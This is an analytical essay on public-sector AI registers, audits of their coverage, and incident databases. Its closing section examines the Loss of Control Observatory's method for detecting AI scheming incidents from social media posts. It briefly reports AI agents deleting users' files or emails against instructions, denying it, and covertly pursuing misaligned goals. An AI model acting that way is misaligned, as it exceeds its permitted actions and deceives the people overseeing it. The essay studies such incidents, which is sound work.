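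Dutch agencies also have a reason to understate risk. The EU's AI Act puts strict requirements on high-risk systems, including registration, and each agency initially decides which of its own systems are high-risk. Three agencies that used AI to compare fingerprints placed it in three different risk categories. They may all have been right, because the category depends on the system's purpose. But an agency that wants less paperwork can choose the lower category, and the system may then never appear in the register. In August 2025 the Dutch government conceded in its *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI en algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025) that progress on registration was still insufficient.

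GAO's 2023 audit examined inventories from 20 American agencies and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of them. "Incomplete" here mostly means that an entry lacked required details, such as whether the system was in use yet. Two agencies had also listed things that they later decided were not AI. The figure covers only problems with existing entries, so it doesn't measure how many systems the agencies left out. These problems can also be slow to fix. After the Department of Homeland Security accepted GAO's recommendation, GAO again found gaps in the department's next inventory.

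A later audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), comes closer to measuring coverage by comparing the inventory that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keeps internally with the one it publishes. In December 2024 the internal list had 107 uses and the public one had 49. By June 2025 the internal list had grown to 126, of which the IRS had marked 65 as too sensitive to publish or as research exempt from publication. GAO doesn't break down the 65, so outsiders can't tell how many are sensitive and how many are only early research.

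The government's rules allow these omissions, so the IRS could publish fewer than half of its AI uses and still comply fully. A reader of the public list could not detect the omissions without GAO's report.

The internal list had gaps as well. In August 2022 the IRS reported ten uses. GAO found another 43 that had started by then but did not appear in the internal inventory until 2023 or later. The first list therefore covered at most 19% of the uses now known to have existed (10 of 53), although the rules at the time may not have required the IRS to include every one. One tool, which looks for potential insider threats among IRS computer users, took more than two and a half years to appear. A recent inventory may turn out to be similarly incomplete after a few more years of late entries.

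Some tools were missing because the staff responsible for them didn't think the requirement applied. The IRS had not listed the AI that a contractor, ID.me, uses to verify taxpayers' identities, partly because the officials managing the contract did not know the company used AI. The agency's criminal investigators had left out several purchased tools that gather information online to build cases. They told GAO that the 2024 instructions were unclear about commercial products and they planned to submit seven more uses.

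GAO also found at least one quality problem in each of 62 entries. Over a quarter of all the uses had no stated benefit. The IRS had suspended its quality reviews in early 2025 after losing staff, and officials said they would rather have a partial entry than none. That is the right choice for coverage, since outsiders need at least a system's name to ask about it.

The Small Business Administration (SBA) published no inventory for 2021 to 2024. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* explains how this happened. For the first three years, officials believed the agency had no AI to report, but they had asked only within the office of the chief information officer. Elsewhere in the agency, staff had been using machine learning since 2021 to detect fraud in pandemic loans. In 2024 the agency compiled an internal list of 21 uses and said on its website that it would publish an inventory by December,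 but it never did. The staff responsible had left by the time GAO asked why, and nobody had written down the decisions.

The SBA finally published an inventory in March 2026. It had seven entries, all pilots or earlier-stage projects that did not yet involve end users. The fraud tool, the agency's most consequential known AI system, could have affected real loan applicants, but it never appeared on a public inventory while the agency used it. A count of the SBA's published entries would therefore have shown the agency starting to use AI only after it had stopped using this tool.

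### Estimating the total from two lists

Most governments have no audit of this kind, but statisticians can estimate a hidden total from two incomplete lists. Biologists use this method to count animals. Suppose a biologist catches, marks and releases 100 fish in a lake. A week later she catches 80 fish, and 20 of them have marks. Marked fish are a quarter of the second catch, so they are probably about a quarter of all the fish in the lake, which would then hold about 400.

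With registers, appearing on the first list is the equivalent of having a mark. Call the number of systems on the first list n1, the number on the second n2, the number on both m, and the unknown total N. If the second list is equally likely to include any system, its share of the first list should be about the same as its share of all systems:

m ÷ n1 ≈ n2 ÷ N, so N ≈ n1 × n2 ÷ m

This simple version tends to be too high when the overlap is small, and it gives no answer when the overlap is zero. Statisticians therefore usually adjust it slightly:

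N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

For the fish, this gives 389 instead of 400.

In Canada, about 288 of Redden's 303 entries (95%) are federal, and the official register has 409 entries. Nobody seems to have published which entries appear on both lists, so the overlaps in this table are assumptions, chosen to show how the estimate changes with the overlap.

| Assumed overlap | Different systems on the two lists | Estimated total | Estimated number on neither list |
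|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 647 | 2,322 | 1,675 |
| 100 | 597 | 1,172 | 575 |
| 200 | 497 | 589 | 92 |

If the lists share 100 systems, Canada's federal government has roughly 1,170 and the official register covers about 35% of them. If they share 200, it has roughly 590 and the register covers about 70%. The number of systems on neither list falls from 575 in the first case to 92 in the second. The size of the gap therefore depends on the overlap, which a researcher could find by comparing the two lists line by line.

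The second column needs much weaker assumptions than the third. It is the total number of entries in the lists after removing duplicates (288 + 409 − m). If the entries are real, this is a minimum for the number of systems that departments have used, tested or planned.

Chance also affects the estimate. Its standard error is

√[(n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)(n1 − m)(n2 − m) ÷ ((m + 1)² × (m + 2))]

With an overlap of 100, this comes to about 81, so the usual 95% margin is about 160 systems either way. That margin is valid only if the method's assumptions hold, and they almost certainly don't hold for these two lists.

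### Why the estimate could be badly wrong

Redden's total dates from April 2024 and the government's from November 2025. If a department scrapped a tool between those dates and left it off the official register, the tool can't be part of the overlap, and a smaller overlap makes the estimate too high. If this had happened to a fifth of Redden's systems, the estimate would be about 25% too high (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). The official register includes some retired systems, which should reduce the error. Systems added between the two dates are not a serious problem in themselves, because the formula then estimates the total at the later date.

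Different definitions of AI usually push the estimate in the same direction. The Canadian government left out AI inside low-risk commercial products, such as spell checkers. Any such products on Redden's list would count towards n1 but could never match an official entry. The same would happen in the Netherlands, where the court counted only systems that learn from data, while the Dutch register also includes simpler algorithms that follow fixed rules. Dutch law doesn't establish which definition to use. *Netherlands* (2026) reports that no national act defines an automated administrative decision and that many policy documents have their own definitions.

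Names cause a similar problem. If Redden lists a tool as Chinook and the department lists it under another name, a researcher may count one system as two. Departments also share software. Several have copied or adapted CANChat, the Canadian broadcasting regulator's chatbot, so one list might give it a single entry where the other gives it five. The IRS had one entry for a tool that it first used to select tax returns for research audits and later used in two other units to look for tax evasion and errors, but GAO thought these were separate uses with separate risks.

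Shared sources have the opposite effect, and this may be the most serious problem for Canada. The Government of Canada (2025) assembled its register partly from access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions, the same kinds of records Redden had used. A system is therefore more likely to be on both lists or on neither, depending on whether officials ever mentioned it to Parliament.

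Suppose a government has 1,000 systems, but only 400 of them have left a paper trail. Two careful researchers, working separately, each find half of those 400. They will have about 100 systems in common, so the formula gives a total of about 400 (200 × 200 ÷ 100), which misses all 600 systems without a paper trail.

These errors partly cancel out, but nobody knows by how much. A researcher could correct many of the errors that inflate the estimate by using a single definition and date, removing retired systems and asking departments about doubtful matches. The shared sources would still make the estimate too low, so the result would be a plausible minimum for the number of systems. That is more useful than a precise-looking total that could be too high or too low.

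A better solution is to find a second list with different origins, such as an auditor's survey, because a department's answer to an auditor doesn't depend on whether a journalist or an MP has ever asked about the system. Even a small survey would help. If an auditor picked 100 working systems at random from several departments and found 30 of them on the public register, the register would cover about 30% of the systems those departments knew about, and the estimate wouldn't require the formula.

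### What goes missing most often

Omissions are more likely in policing and security, where agencies have strong reasons to keep their tools off a public list. In the Dutch audit, the police reported 23 AI systems in use, more than any other organisation. Scassa found 13 entries related to policing in the Dutch register in 2026, including face recognition and software that predicts crime. The dates and definitions differ, but the register apparently had fewer entries for all of policing than the number of systems the police alone had reported two years earlier. Still, the 13 entries show that a government can publish information about such tools. Scassa argues that face recognition and predictive policing belong on a register, while some fraud-detection tools may need more discretion.

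Secrecy can also keep systems off internal inventories that the public never sees. The IRS's criminal investigators told GAO that they might have left tools out of the agency's internal inventory because listing them would have revealed too much to colleagues outside law enforcement. GAO suggested that they put a general description in the main inventory and keep the details in a separate one. Without at least a general description, the officials responsible for overseeing the agency's AI can't know which tools it has.

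A system can also appear on a register with little explanation of how it is used. The Canada Border Services Agency has an entry for SSAName3, which flags travellers and goods that may be high-risk. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system on the register. Das and colleagues point out that the register has almost nothing on how officers review the flags, so a traveller can't tell whether a flag is a suggestion or leads automatically to a search.

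Local government may be the largest gap. Local and regional authorities use most of the AI systems in the Dutch public sector, according to the *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024), yet the 433 systems counted by the Court of Audit came from central government and national bodies. The same report cites surveys in which municipal organisations had limited oversight of their own AI, and only a few local audit bodies had looked into it, sporadically. Municipalities can add systems to the Dutch register, but only those they know they have.

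Other countries' lists are even narrower. The American inventories and Canada's official register cover only federal bodies, and Redden's register is almost entirely federal too. Ontario requires its ministries to report their AI uses every year to another ministry, but not to the public. Schools, hospitals and police in Canada mostly answer to provinces and cities, so Canadians are likely to encounter public-sector AI in places these registers barely cover. In the United States, the Atlas of Surveillance partly fills this gap for local policing but doesn't cover local welfare or housing offices.

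Small suppliers are probably easier to miss than large ones, though there is less evidence about them. Microsoft supplied 46 of the systems on the Canadian register. If one department forgets to list a Microsoft product, a researcher may see it in another department's entries and ask about the omission. A product from a small company with a single government customer may leave only one contract behind, and the contract may not mention AI. IRS procurement officials told GAO that contracts tend to describe the result the agency wants, not the technology that will produce it. As of May 2025, they had no plans to search their existing contracts for AI, leaving thousands of documents unexamined. One official who had tried a keyword search thought searching the contracts would be feasible.

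AI features inside ordinary software are the hardest to count, partly because governments choose to leave many of them out. American rules let agencies omit some common commercial products, and Canada's register has a similar exclusion. This keeps the lists manageable, but agencies also miss features they never decided to exclude. One organisation told the Algemene Rekenkamer that IT systems increasingly contain AI, and that there was now a real chance of acquiring it unknowingly. A supplier could add such a feature in a routine update, without a new contract for anyone to find.

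Exempting a product also assumes that its risk is the same however people use it. Scassa contrasts an official who occasionally asks a chatbot to summarise a document with a tribunal that routinely uses one to summarise the evidence before it. She would require disclosure of the tribunal's use but perhaps not the official's. Both could be using the same assistant under the same licence, so a register that exempts the product would leave out the tribunal's use too.

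## Whether the inventories have changed policy

Governments publish much more about their AI than they did when the British and Canadian TAG registers opened. The people who keep those registers campaigned for this, but so did legislators, unions and other charities, and governments had their own reasons to find out what AI their departments were using. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the change the inventories caused.

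### What would count as proof

A convincing case that an inventory changed policy needs a change in conduct, such as a department naming a tool, rewriting a rule or switching a system off. It also needs a documented path from the inventory to that decision, such as a court judgment that relies on an entry or an official's memo that cites one. Finally, it needs evidence that the change probably wouldn't have happened, or would have happened later, without the inventory.

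The organisations that keep inventories also file information requests, write to ministers and go to court, so a policy change may result from that work rather than from the inventory. If Public Law Project gets a department to name a tool, the charity deserves credit, but a letter might have achieved the same result without the published list. The distinction matters to a donor choosing whether to fund another year of the register or another lawyer.

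A researcher could test this by comparing the tools on the British register with similar tools that came to light later, to see whether departments documented, altered or dropped the listed ones sooner. The comparison would be imperfect because the charity lists tools it finds worrying, which might have attracted attention anyway. Nobody seems to have tried it. The evidence so far consists mostly of dates, and of documents that do or don't mention an inventory.

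An inventory could plausibly lead to press coverage, litigation, new disclosure rules, or officials changing or withdrawing a system. The evidence for these effects gets weaker roughly in that order, although the later ones would do more to help someone whose payments have stopped.

### Press coverage and questions in Parliament

The evidence on press coverage is strong because the stories name Joanna Redden's Canadian register. CTV News covered its launch in April 2024. Global News' *Federal government planning public registry for its new AI projects* (2025) also mentioned her work, as an earlier attempt at the count the government was planning.

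The Canadian register was also cited in Parliament. On 19 September 2024, a senator asked the public safety minister about bias in the AI tools of the border agency and the federal police, both of which the minister is responsible for. The senator cited the register for the claim that the government was using about 303 automated tools, according to the Senate of Canada's *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). This is the clearest case of a Canadian legislator using the register, and it shows that such a list can help legislators ask ministers fairly specific questions.

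However, the number was cited without its qualifications. The list includes a few tools from outside the federal government, and it covers projects as well as tools in daily use. An exchange in the Senate also does not change policy by itself. It would count as a step towards policy change if the minister had then ordered a review of the tools, for example, but there is no sign of one.

### Lawsuits

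Public Law Project's research has supported legal action. Its challenge to the Home Office's sham-marriage tool drew on the redacted assessment and the criteria it had obtained through information requests. But the charity began that work in 2020 and announced the challenge eight days after the register opened in February 2023, so the register can't have prompted the challenge.

The register may still help other lawyers. The training slides that Baldwin and colleagues prepared for housing lawyers reproduced its entries on benefits, so there is a documented route from the register to people who bring cases. No judgment seems to have depended on an entry. However, a lawyer who finds a tool on the register would normally obtain the underlying documents and cite those in court, so the register's part in a case could easily go unrecorded.

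Two of the best-known legal victories over government algorithms came before either TAG register existed. A Dutch court ruled against SyRI in February 2020. That August, the Home Office stopped using a tool that sorted visa applications, after a legal challenge by Foxglove and the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants. Outsiders can therefore get a system stopped without a register. There is good evidence that research by watchdogs leads to litigation, but only weak evidence that inventories do.

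### Britain's disclosure rules

Independent tracking is most likely to have affected the rules in Britain, where the organisation that keeps the independent register also campaigned for an official one. In 2021 the government created the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common format for describing algorithmic tools. Publication was voluntary, and few departments published records.

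In March 2022, eleven months before the TAG register opened, the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee called for full participation in the standard to be mandatory. It found that, without a central list of the technologies in use, it was "virtually impossible to find out where and how they are being used".

In March 2023 the government published a white paper on regulating AI and invited comments until June. Public Law Project responded and, that June, also organised a joint statement with other groups. They asked for a legal duty to list on a public register any tool that makes or supports significant decisions about people, as the charity recounts in *Securing meaningful transparency of public sector use of AI*. On 6 February 2024 the government announced that the standard would become a requirement for all government departments.

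The timing is consistent with the charity having influenced the decision. It had a list, asked for a mandatory register, and got part of what it wanted eight months later. But the Lords committee had asked for much the same, and a minister could see from the official register alone that the voluntary scheme was failing. The register had described six tools in February 2023 and had only seven records in March 2024.

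The best-known campaign document came too late to have caused the requirement, which the government announced in February 2024. Public Law Project's *The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard and the need for a statutory duty* is a letter sent that March to the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, by more than 30 organisations, academics and lawyers, including trade unions and a bishop. They welcomed the requirement and wanted Parliament to write it into the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, then before the House of Lords, and to extend it to other public authorities.

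The signatories pointed out that the Home Office and the Department for Work and Pensions used tools covered by the standard but had never submitted a record, and cited the TAG register in a footnote for details. An official register can't support this argument because it doesn't distinguish departments that fail to submit records from those that have none to submit. In its publicity for the letter, Public Law Project compared the 55 tools on its own list with the government's seven records. The TAG register thus gave the campaign its best evidence of non-participation, although no document shows that this evidence influenced a minister.

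The campaign did not win the legal duty it sought. A peer had already tabled an amendment when the signatories wrote, but the bill fell when Parliament was dissolved for the July 2024 general election. Its successor, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, does not require public bodies to publish these records. The requirement therefore rests on guidance, which departments can ignore with less risk than a statute.

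In August 2024, between the two bills, officials told the Guardian that the government would soon name AI tools used by central departments on the official register. The newspaper called this a victory for campaigners. The new government had at least publicly promised to carry out its predecessor's policy, and pressure from campaigners may well have sped up that promise. But the promise added little to the February requirement, and departments were slow to keep it. In September 2025 the ICO still had to order the Department for Work and Pensions to release the names of tools awaiting publication.

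The duty could still return. The Law Commission, the official body that recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, has taken on a project about automated decision-making by public bodies. Its recommendations won't bind Parliament, and it is too early to count the project as an effect of the register.

British departments now publish records that they used to withhold. Public Law Project's campaigning probably contributed to this change. It is plausible but unproven that its register made a separate contribution, and the Lords committee's report is about as good an explanation for the February 2024 requirement.

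### Canada's two registers

In Canada the dates are more suggestive of influence. Redden's team opened its register in April 2024 and wrote in The Conversation that one of its aims was to advance discussion of the need for properly funded public registers. The government opened its own register, which covers federal departments, in November 2025.

Several events in between could connect the two. The Government of Canada's *Consultations on the AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service* describes two of them. On 24 April 2024 Anita Anand, then President of the Treasury Board, announced that the government would write a strategy for its own use of AI. On 27 May she met academics from several universities, including Western, where Redden works. The government didn't publish the attendees' names, and even if Redden attended, nothing shows that anyone discussed a register.

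In March 2025, the Government of Canada's *AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service 2025-2027* committed the government to "prioritize the establishment of a public register" of its AI systems. The strategy's section explaining what such registers are cites official examples from the United States, the Netherlands, Scotland, Catalonia and several cities, but does not mention the independent register of Canada's federal tools.

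The Government of Canada recorded in December 2025 that staff had scanned good practice "from research, multilateral organizations, and other jurisdictions" and used the results to help choose the fields for its register. Redden's register is the kind of research such a scan ought to find, but the record lists no sources. When the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat launched the government's register, it talked about public trust, efficiency and avoiding duplicated work, but did not mention Redden's.

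No public document, then, seems to link the two registers. That silence is weaker evidence against a link than it may appear, because officials seldom credit their critics. Suppose there was an even chance that Redden's register influenced the decision, and that officials who had been influenced would admit it in public only one time in five. (Both numbers are invented.) The probability of influence, given that nobody has admitted it, is then

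(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.44

The silence lowers the probability only from 50% to 44%. Requesting the scan itself under Canada's access-to-information law would be a better way to find out. If the scan includes Redden's register, the documented path would exist, at least for the choice of fields.

The rival explanations are a bigger problem for the claim. Redden's team acknowledged in April 2024 that many organisations and official review bodies were already calling for public registers. The Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada (PIPSC), a federal union, says in *TBS Strategy on Artificial Intelligence Falls Short of Expectations* that it had long advocated a register of all government AI, and that the government's chief data officer had committed to one before the strategy came out. The union complained that the strategy failed to deliver a register, which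 seems a little harsh given that the strategy promised to make one a priority.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *What We Heard Report* (2026) also presents the register as a response to members of the public, who asked for more openness about government AI during consultations on open government from March 2024 to November 2025. The in-person sessions drew 372 participants, but the online surveys were small, with 105 responses in the first round and 22 in the last. Some of these people may have read about Redden's findings in the news, in which case the consultation would be part of how those findings led to the register, rather than a competing explanation. The published summary doesn't show whether this happened.

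Officials also wanted the register for their own use. Kara Beckles, who oversees responsible data at the Treasury Board, told Global News in 2025 that the government had no "full and complete list" of its AI and needed one. Departments were starting more AI projects, and she did not want five of them building the same tool. Because the government was trying to cut spending and buy more AI, it would probably have compiled an internal list eventually.

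Efficiency explains why a government would keep a list better than it explains why it would publish one, though. Departments can avoid building the same chatbot twice by sharing information internally, and Ontario collects such information from its ministries without publishing it. Outside pressure seems the more likely reason for publication, and Redden's register was part of that pressure. The government may also have been embarrassed that a professor had counted nearly 300 federal projects when it could not. The Canadian evidence is slightly weaker than the British, because nobody has documented officials responding to a campaign by the register's keepers.

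The official register is still changing. The government consulted the public through an online form from January to March 2026. Scassa, the law professor, responded by asking for a searchable website, links to each system's impact assessments, and information on when a human reviews the output. She also suggested disclosing whether a system had reduced backlogs, saved money or led to complaints, and asked how often departments would have to update their entries.

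The Government of Canada promised to report in autumn 2026 on what it heard in its consultation, but the report does not seem to have appeared by early December. The second version of the register, due by the end of the year, will show whether outsiders influenced the content. If it includes links to impact assessments and a field on human review, the consultation records should show who asked for them, so their influence will be much easier to trace than it was for the first version.

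### Police surveillance in American cities

The Atlas of Surveillance should have a good chance of affecting policy, because American city councils can restrict what their police buy. A councillor can look up her town in a minute and ask the police chief about any drones the Atlas lists.

Even so, there doesn't seem to be a documented case of an ordinance, a council vote or a court ruling that depended on an Atlas entry. The Atlas also couldn't have caused some landmark decisions, such as the 2019 bans on city departments using face recognition in San Francisco and Oakland, because the national site opened a year later.

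Some of the influence would not appear in public records. A resident who checks the Atlas before a council meeting will probably mention the drones and not the database, and the minutes will show only that a member of the public spoke. EFF could find out more by asking users what they did with an entry, then looking for the result in council papers. Until someone does this, the influence on local surveillance rules is plausible but unproven.

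The clearest American case of an outside list informing an official's decision concerns hiring software. When New York City's enforcement department checked employers' bias audits, it took the employers' names from outsiders' publications. This link is documented, and nobody has suggested another source for the names. But conduct changed little, because the department missed most of the potential problems that the state comptroller's staff later found.

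### What follows a recorded incident

Incident databases could also change policy by confronting a company or agency with a public record of the harm it did. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka of the University of Cambridge examined what happened after such harms were made public. They downloaded the AI Incident Database in March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports about them. Since 2023 the database's editors had been tagging reports that contained an official response from whoever built or used the AI system.

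Only 48 of the incidents (5%) had a response. Even that overstates the matter, because the 163 tagged reports mostly didn't fit the editors' own definition. Many recorded what parents, victims or legislators had done. Others quoted a company's reply to a journalist, often one that blamed a supplier or the user. Five reports were official statements that the responsible organisation had volunteered. (The study also gives the total as 64 reports in one place, but 163 matches its finding that 97% did not meet the definition.)

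The organisations that volunteered statements expressed an intention to learn, but Richards and colleagues found nothing in the statements about what the organisations had learned or would do differently. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages in 2016. A company whose security robot ran into a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre issued a "field incident report". Google admitted that its Gemini chatbot had produced inaccurate historical images.

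Incidents were more likely to receive a response when nobody could identify who had built or deployed the system than when one organisation was known to have done both. Incidents with neither party identified made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents with a response, which implies a response rate of about 15%. Incidents in which one organisation had both built and deployed the system made up about 45% of the database but only 33% of those with a response, which implies a rate of just under 4%.

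Most of the incidents with no identifiable party involve deepfakes, and society at large responds to them. In 2023 pupils at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that someone had made fake nude images of girls there. Parents organised, the police investigated, and a 14-year-old victim started a charity and lobbied in Washington with her mother. New Jersey committed to drafting new laws, and two members of Congress reintroduced a federal bill. The database lists 21 responses to this incident.

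Policy changed in that case, and the database recorded the change well, but the researchers' account does not describe the database as a cause. The successful pressure came from the family, who went to lawmakers directly, and from newspapers, which spread the story.

When an identifiable company or agency took action beyond making a statement, a law or a court was usually involved. In seven of the incidents that drew a response, the system harmed users of the company that had built and deployed it. Authorities held the company to account in three of these, in some cases under existing trading or data protection law. The other four mostly led to acknowledgements or temporary fixes. Detroit police changed how they used face recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. This was the only response the researchers found among the typical cases of government use.

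The victim's status may also matter. Microsoft wrote a blog post when Tay offended users, but opened a formal investigation within a month when one of its systems harmed another organisation. The researchers rightly call this evidence tentative, because the incidents happened years apart and differed in many other ways.

These figures don't measure how often AI harm leads to a response, because journalists choose which incidents to cover and the database's editors choose which follow-up stories to add. Some editors stop looking when the articles become repetitive or they run out of time. The tagging also began years after the database did, so editors may have missed responses to older incidents, and a fix that a company made quietly would not be recorded. The 5% figure is best read as the share of recorded incidents in which editors noticed and tagged a public reaction.

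The evidence that incident databases or inventories get systems altered or withdrawn is therefore very weak. Where systems did change, as in Detroit and at the Home Office, the change resulted from a court case. Incident databases have had more success in teaching. Richards and colleagues cite a study in which students on an undergraduate machine-learning course understood AI harms better and felt more urgency about them after working with the AI Incident Database. Some of those students will go on to build AI systems, so this could matter eventually, but any effect would be nearly impossible to trace.

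### Whether a new register is a success

New disclosure rules are the most important change for which campaigners can plausibly claim some credit. How much the rules matter depends on how useful the new registers are. Das and colleagues assessed Canada's official register by examining how each entry describes the system, the office where it is used and the judgement of the people who use it.

Das and colleagues found that 86% of the systems in the register were meant for government employees. The entries mostly emphasise speed, smaller backlogs and lighter workloads. They rarely explain how staff learn to use a system or recognise its mistakes, and many describe tasks in which errors are inevitable without mentioning error. Nearly a quarter don't specify what data the system uses. Someone affected by a decision would learn little from the entries about who made it or how to challenge it.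 The researchers conclude that such a register risks offering "visibility without contestability".

The 86% figure could reassure readers more than it should, because "internal" describes who operates a system, not whom it affects. For example, the employment department has a tool that picks out "essential details" for officers who review applications to hire temporary foreign workers. Only officials use it, but an employer or a worker bears the consequences if it highlights the wrong detail.

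Das and colleagues studied the register's text, not the systems themselves. A department may train its staff well and have a fair appeals process that the register has no space for. This limits what their study can show about Canadian government, but it doesn't excuse the register, because the Government of Canada had committed to publishing how each model was trained, how officials check its quality and how they deal with bias. Scassa's description of the fields in the first version mentions none of these.

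The government can fairly reply that it called this a minimum version and built it from data it already had. Waiting for complete entries would have delayed publication of all 409 names. Even an incomplete entry usually gives the system's name, the department, the developer and a short description, which is enough to write a precise information request instead of a general question about AI.

If border officers keep stopping a lawyer's client, the lawyer could use the entry for SSAName3, the tool that flags travellers, to ask the agency for the instructions its officers follow when they review a flag. Before November 2025, the lawyer might not have known what to ask for. Scassa expects researchers and journalists to find the downloadable data useful, and Das and colleagues have already used it to measure how far the government depends on foreign suppliers.

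This reply seems correct but incomplete, because a lead helps only people with the time and the legal right to follow it. Most travellers will never file a request, and the border agency could refuse the lawyer's for the same reason it gave for not discussing its gun-detection project.

Das and colleagues also worry that registers will become "endpoints rather than entry points for scrutiny". An early sign of this appears in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2026), a June briefing that prepares the minister for questions in Parliament. The note suggests replying that the government maintains a public AI register "to provide transparency". That is a reasonable answer to a general question about openness, but a minister could be tempted to give it when asked why a particular tool flagged a particular traveller, where it would be a poor answer.

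The official register also falls short of what the makers of the independent one asked for. They wanted it to cover business as well as government, and they wanted an independent, properly funded public authority to maintain it. The register covers only federal bodies, and the Treasury Board Secretariat, which runs it, also leads the government's effort to adopt more AI. An office with both jobs has some reason to describe the technology in terms of efficiency. (A separate consultation on AI transparency, described in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026), did ask about tracking serious AI incidents, but it closed only in September.)

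Independent registers therefore remain useful after an official one opens. Das and colleagues relied on Redden's register for the finding that only 4% of its 303 tools, about 12, had a public government assessment, although federal rules require departments to assess automated decision systems and publish the results. The government's register couldn't have supplied that figure because it does not link to the assessments. Watchdogs could also test the claim that sparse records provide leads by filing information requests based on the official entries and counting how many produce a document that explains how a system treats people.

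## Tracking frontier-model incidents from public posts

The Loss of Control Observatory collects posts on X about AI incidents and uses language models to identify those that show an AI system working against its user. These posts can reveal incidents missing from databases that rely on newspapers. For example, if an AI agent deletes a programmer's files and then denies it, newspapers probably won't report it, but the programmer may post a screenshot.

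### What news-based databases miss

Shaffer Shane and colleagues, who built the Observatory's prototype, argued that databases that rely on the press miss some incidents and are slow to record others. Journalists prefer stories that are new or emotional, or that involve measurable harm such as a death. An agent that ignores an instruction and wastes someone's afternoon is too technical and too minor to interest them. A report can also take days, weeks or months to become a database entry, while a government dealing with a dangerous model might need the information within hours or even minutes.

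The paper also compares the two approaches, stating that the AI Incident Database "captured only a small fraction" of the Observatory's incidents from the same period. It gives no number and no method for matching the two lists, so readers can't check the claim.

The Observatory found 698 incidents in its first five months of data, or about 140 a month. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents of every kind between May and July 2026, according to Atherton, or about 49 a month. Part of the difference comes from definitions, because the AI Incident Database requires harm or near harm and some of the Observatory's cases involve neither.

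### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The Observatory's software begins by searching X for posts that mention AI and include an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. A post must also contain a word or phrase that suggests misbehaviour, such as "lie" or "without permission", or a sign of alarm, such as "yikes" or a skull emoji. Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, this search collected 3,391,950 posts.

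A cheap language model then discards clearly irrelevant posts. It is instructed to keep borderline cases, and it kept 183,420 posts, or 5.4%.

A stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scores each of those posts, including any text in the images, from 0 to 9 for evidence of "scheming". Shaffer Shane and colleagues define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that the user or developer doesn't share. They also count behaviour that is only covert or only misaligned, which they call "scheming-related", so an agent that openly disobeys an order can count. They don't report how many of the 698 incidents were both covert and misaligned.

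A post that describes an ordinary error scores 1, and one where an innocent explanation is still plausible scores at most 4. The Observatory counts posts that score 5 or higher, except those about behaviour in experiments.

| Score | What the post shows | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Clear evidence, with scheming-related behaviour more likely than ordinary error, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the post's credibility is in some doubt | 516 |
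| 6 | Strong and credible evidence of behaviour that is limited in scope or severity | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence that would concern a sceptical expert | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but the behaviour is more severe, more clearly strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious behaviour that is both strategic and covert | 0 |

In all, 895 posts scored 5 or more. Some described the same event, so the software grouped posts with similar summaries. It then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, if their wording was at least slightly similar. A final review covered every group with three or more posts. This left 698 incidents. Merging keeps famous cases from being counted many times. For example, one agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails after she had told it to stop, and 112 posts about it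 became a single incident.

The last step also introduced mistakes. Five posts about the coding tool Replit became five incidents, although the paper describes one as "a later report" of the same database deletion and another as a follow-up on the same erased codebase. The fifth was a round-up of misbehaviour by several companies' agents. There were probably two events, and the database deletion had been in the news in July 2025, three months before the data begin. Three extra incidents hardly change a total of 698, but the most careful check in the process missed them, and pairs of posts received no such check. The paper calls the check manual, but its software list names Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for it, so a model may have done some of the work.

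Most incidents also rely on one person's account. Nine widely shared incidents make up 161 of the 895 posts. That leaves 734 posts for the other 689 incidents, so at least 644 of the 698 incidents (92%) come from a single post.

### Whether the scores are reliable

To test the scoring, two experts scored 52 posts with the same 0-to-9 scale. Nine language models then scored the same posts three times each. Shaffer Shane and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which compares the differences between two sets of scores with the differences that chance would produce:

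kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between the scores ÷ average squared difference expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because the formula squares each difference, a four-point disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement.

Suppose two people each give half of the posts a 2 and the other half a 6. If they scored at random, they would differ by four points on half of the posts, for an average squared difference of 8. If they actually differ on only one post in ten, the average is 1.6, and kappa is 1 − 1.6 ÷ 8, or 0.8.

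The two experts had a kappa of 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.77 with their consensus, the highest of any model, and was also the most consistent when it scored the same post again. Both kappas count as "substantial" agreement under the usual guidelines.

This is a reasonable test for a prototype, but it doesn't show that the model is better than an expert. The consensus was normally the average of two experts' scores, and an average contains less random error than one expert's score, so it is easier to agree with. The researchers also chose the best of nine models using the same 52 posts on which they report its score, so 0.77 is probably a little too high.

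More importantly, the test is far too small to show how many of the 895 posts deserved their scores. The model picked them from 183,420 posts, so if it wrongly gave 0.2% of those a score of 5 or more, about 367 of the 895 would be false cases, or two-fifths. Even a perfect result on 52 posts couldn't rule out an error rate of 5%. A better check would be to have experts score a few hundred posts drawn at random from the 895, without seeing the model's scores.

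The experts also had only the same information as the model. If a user had cropped out the instruction that caused the behaviour, the experts' judgements could match the model's completely and still be wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 judges posts about both Claude and its competitors, so the researchers should check whether it is more lenient towards Anthropic's products, which they don't report doing.

### What the agents did

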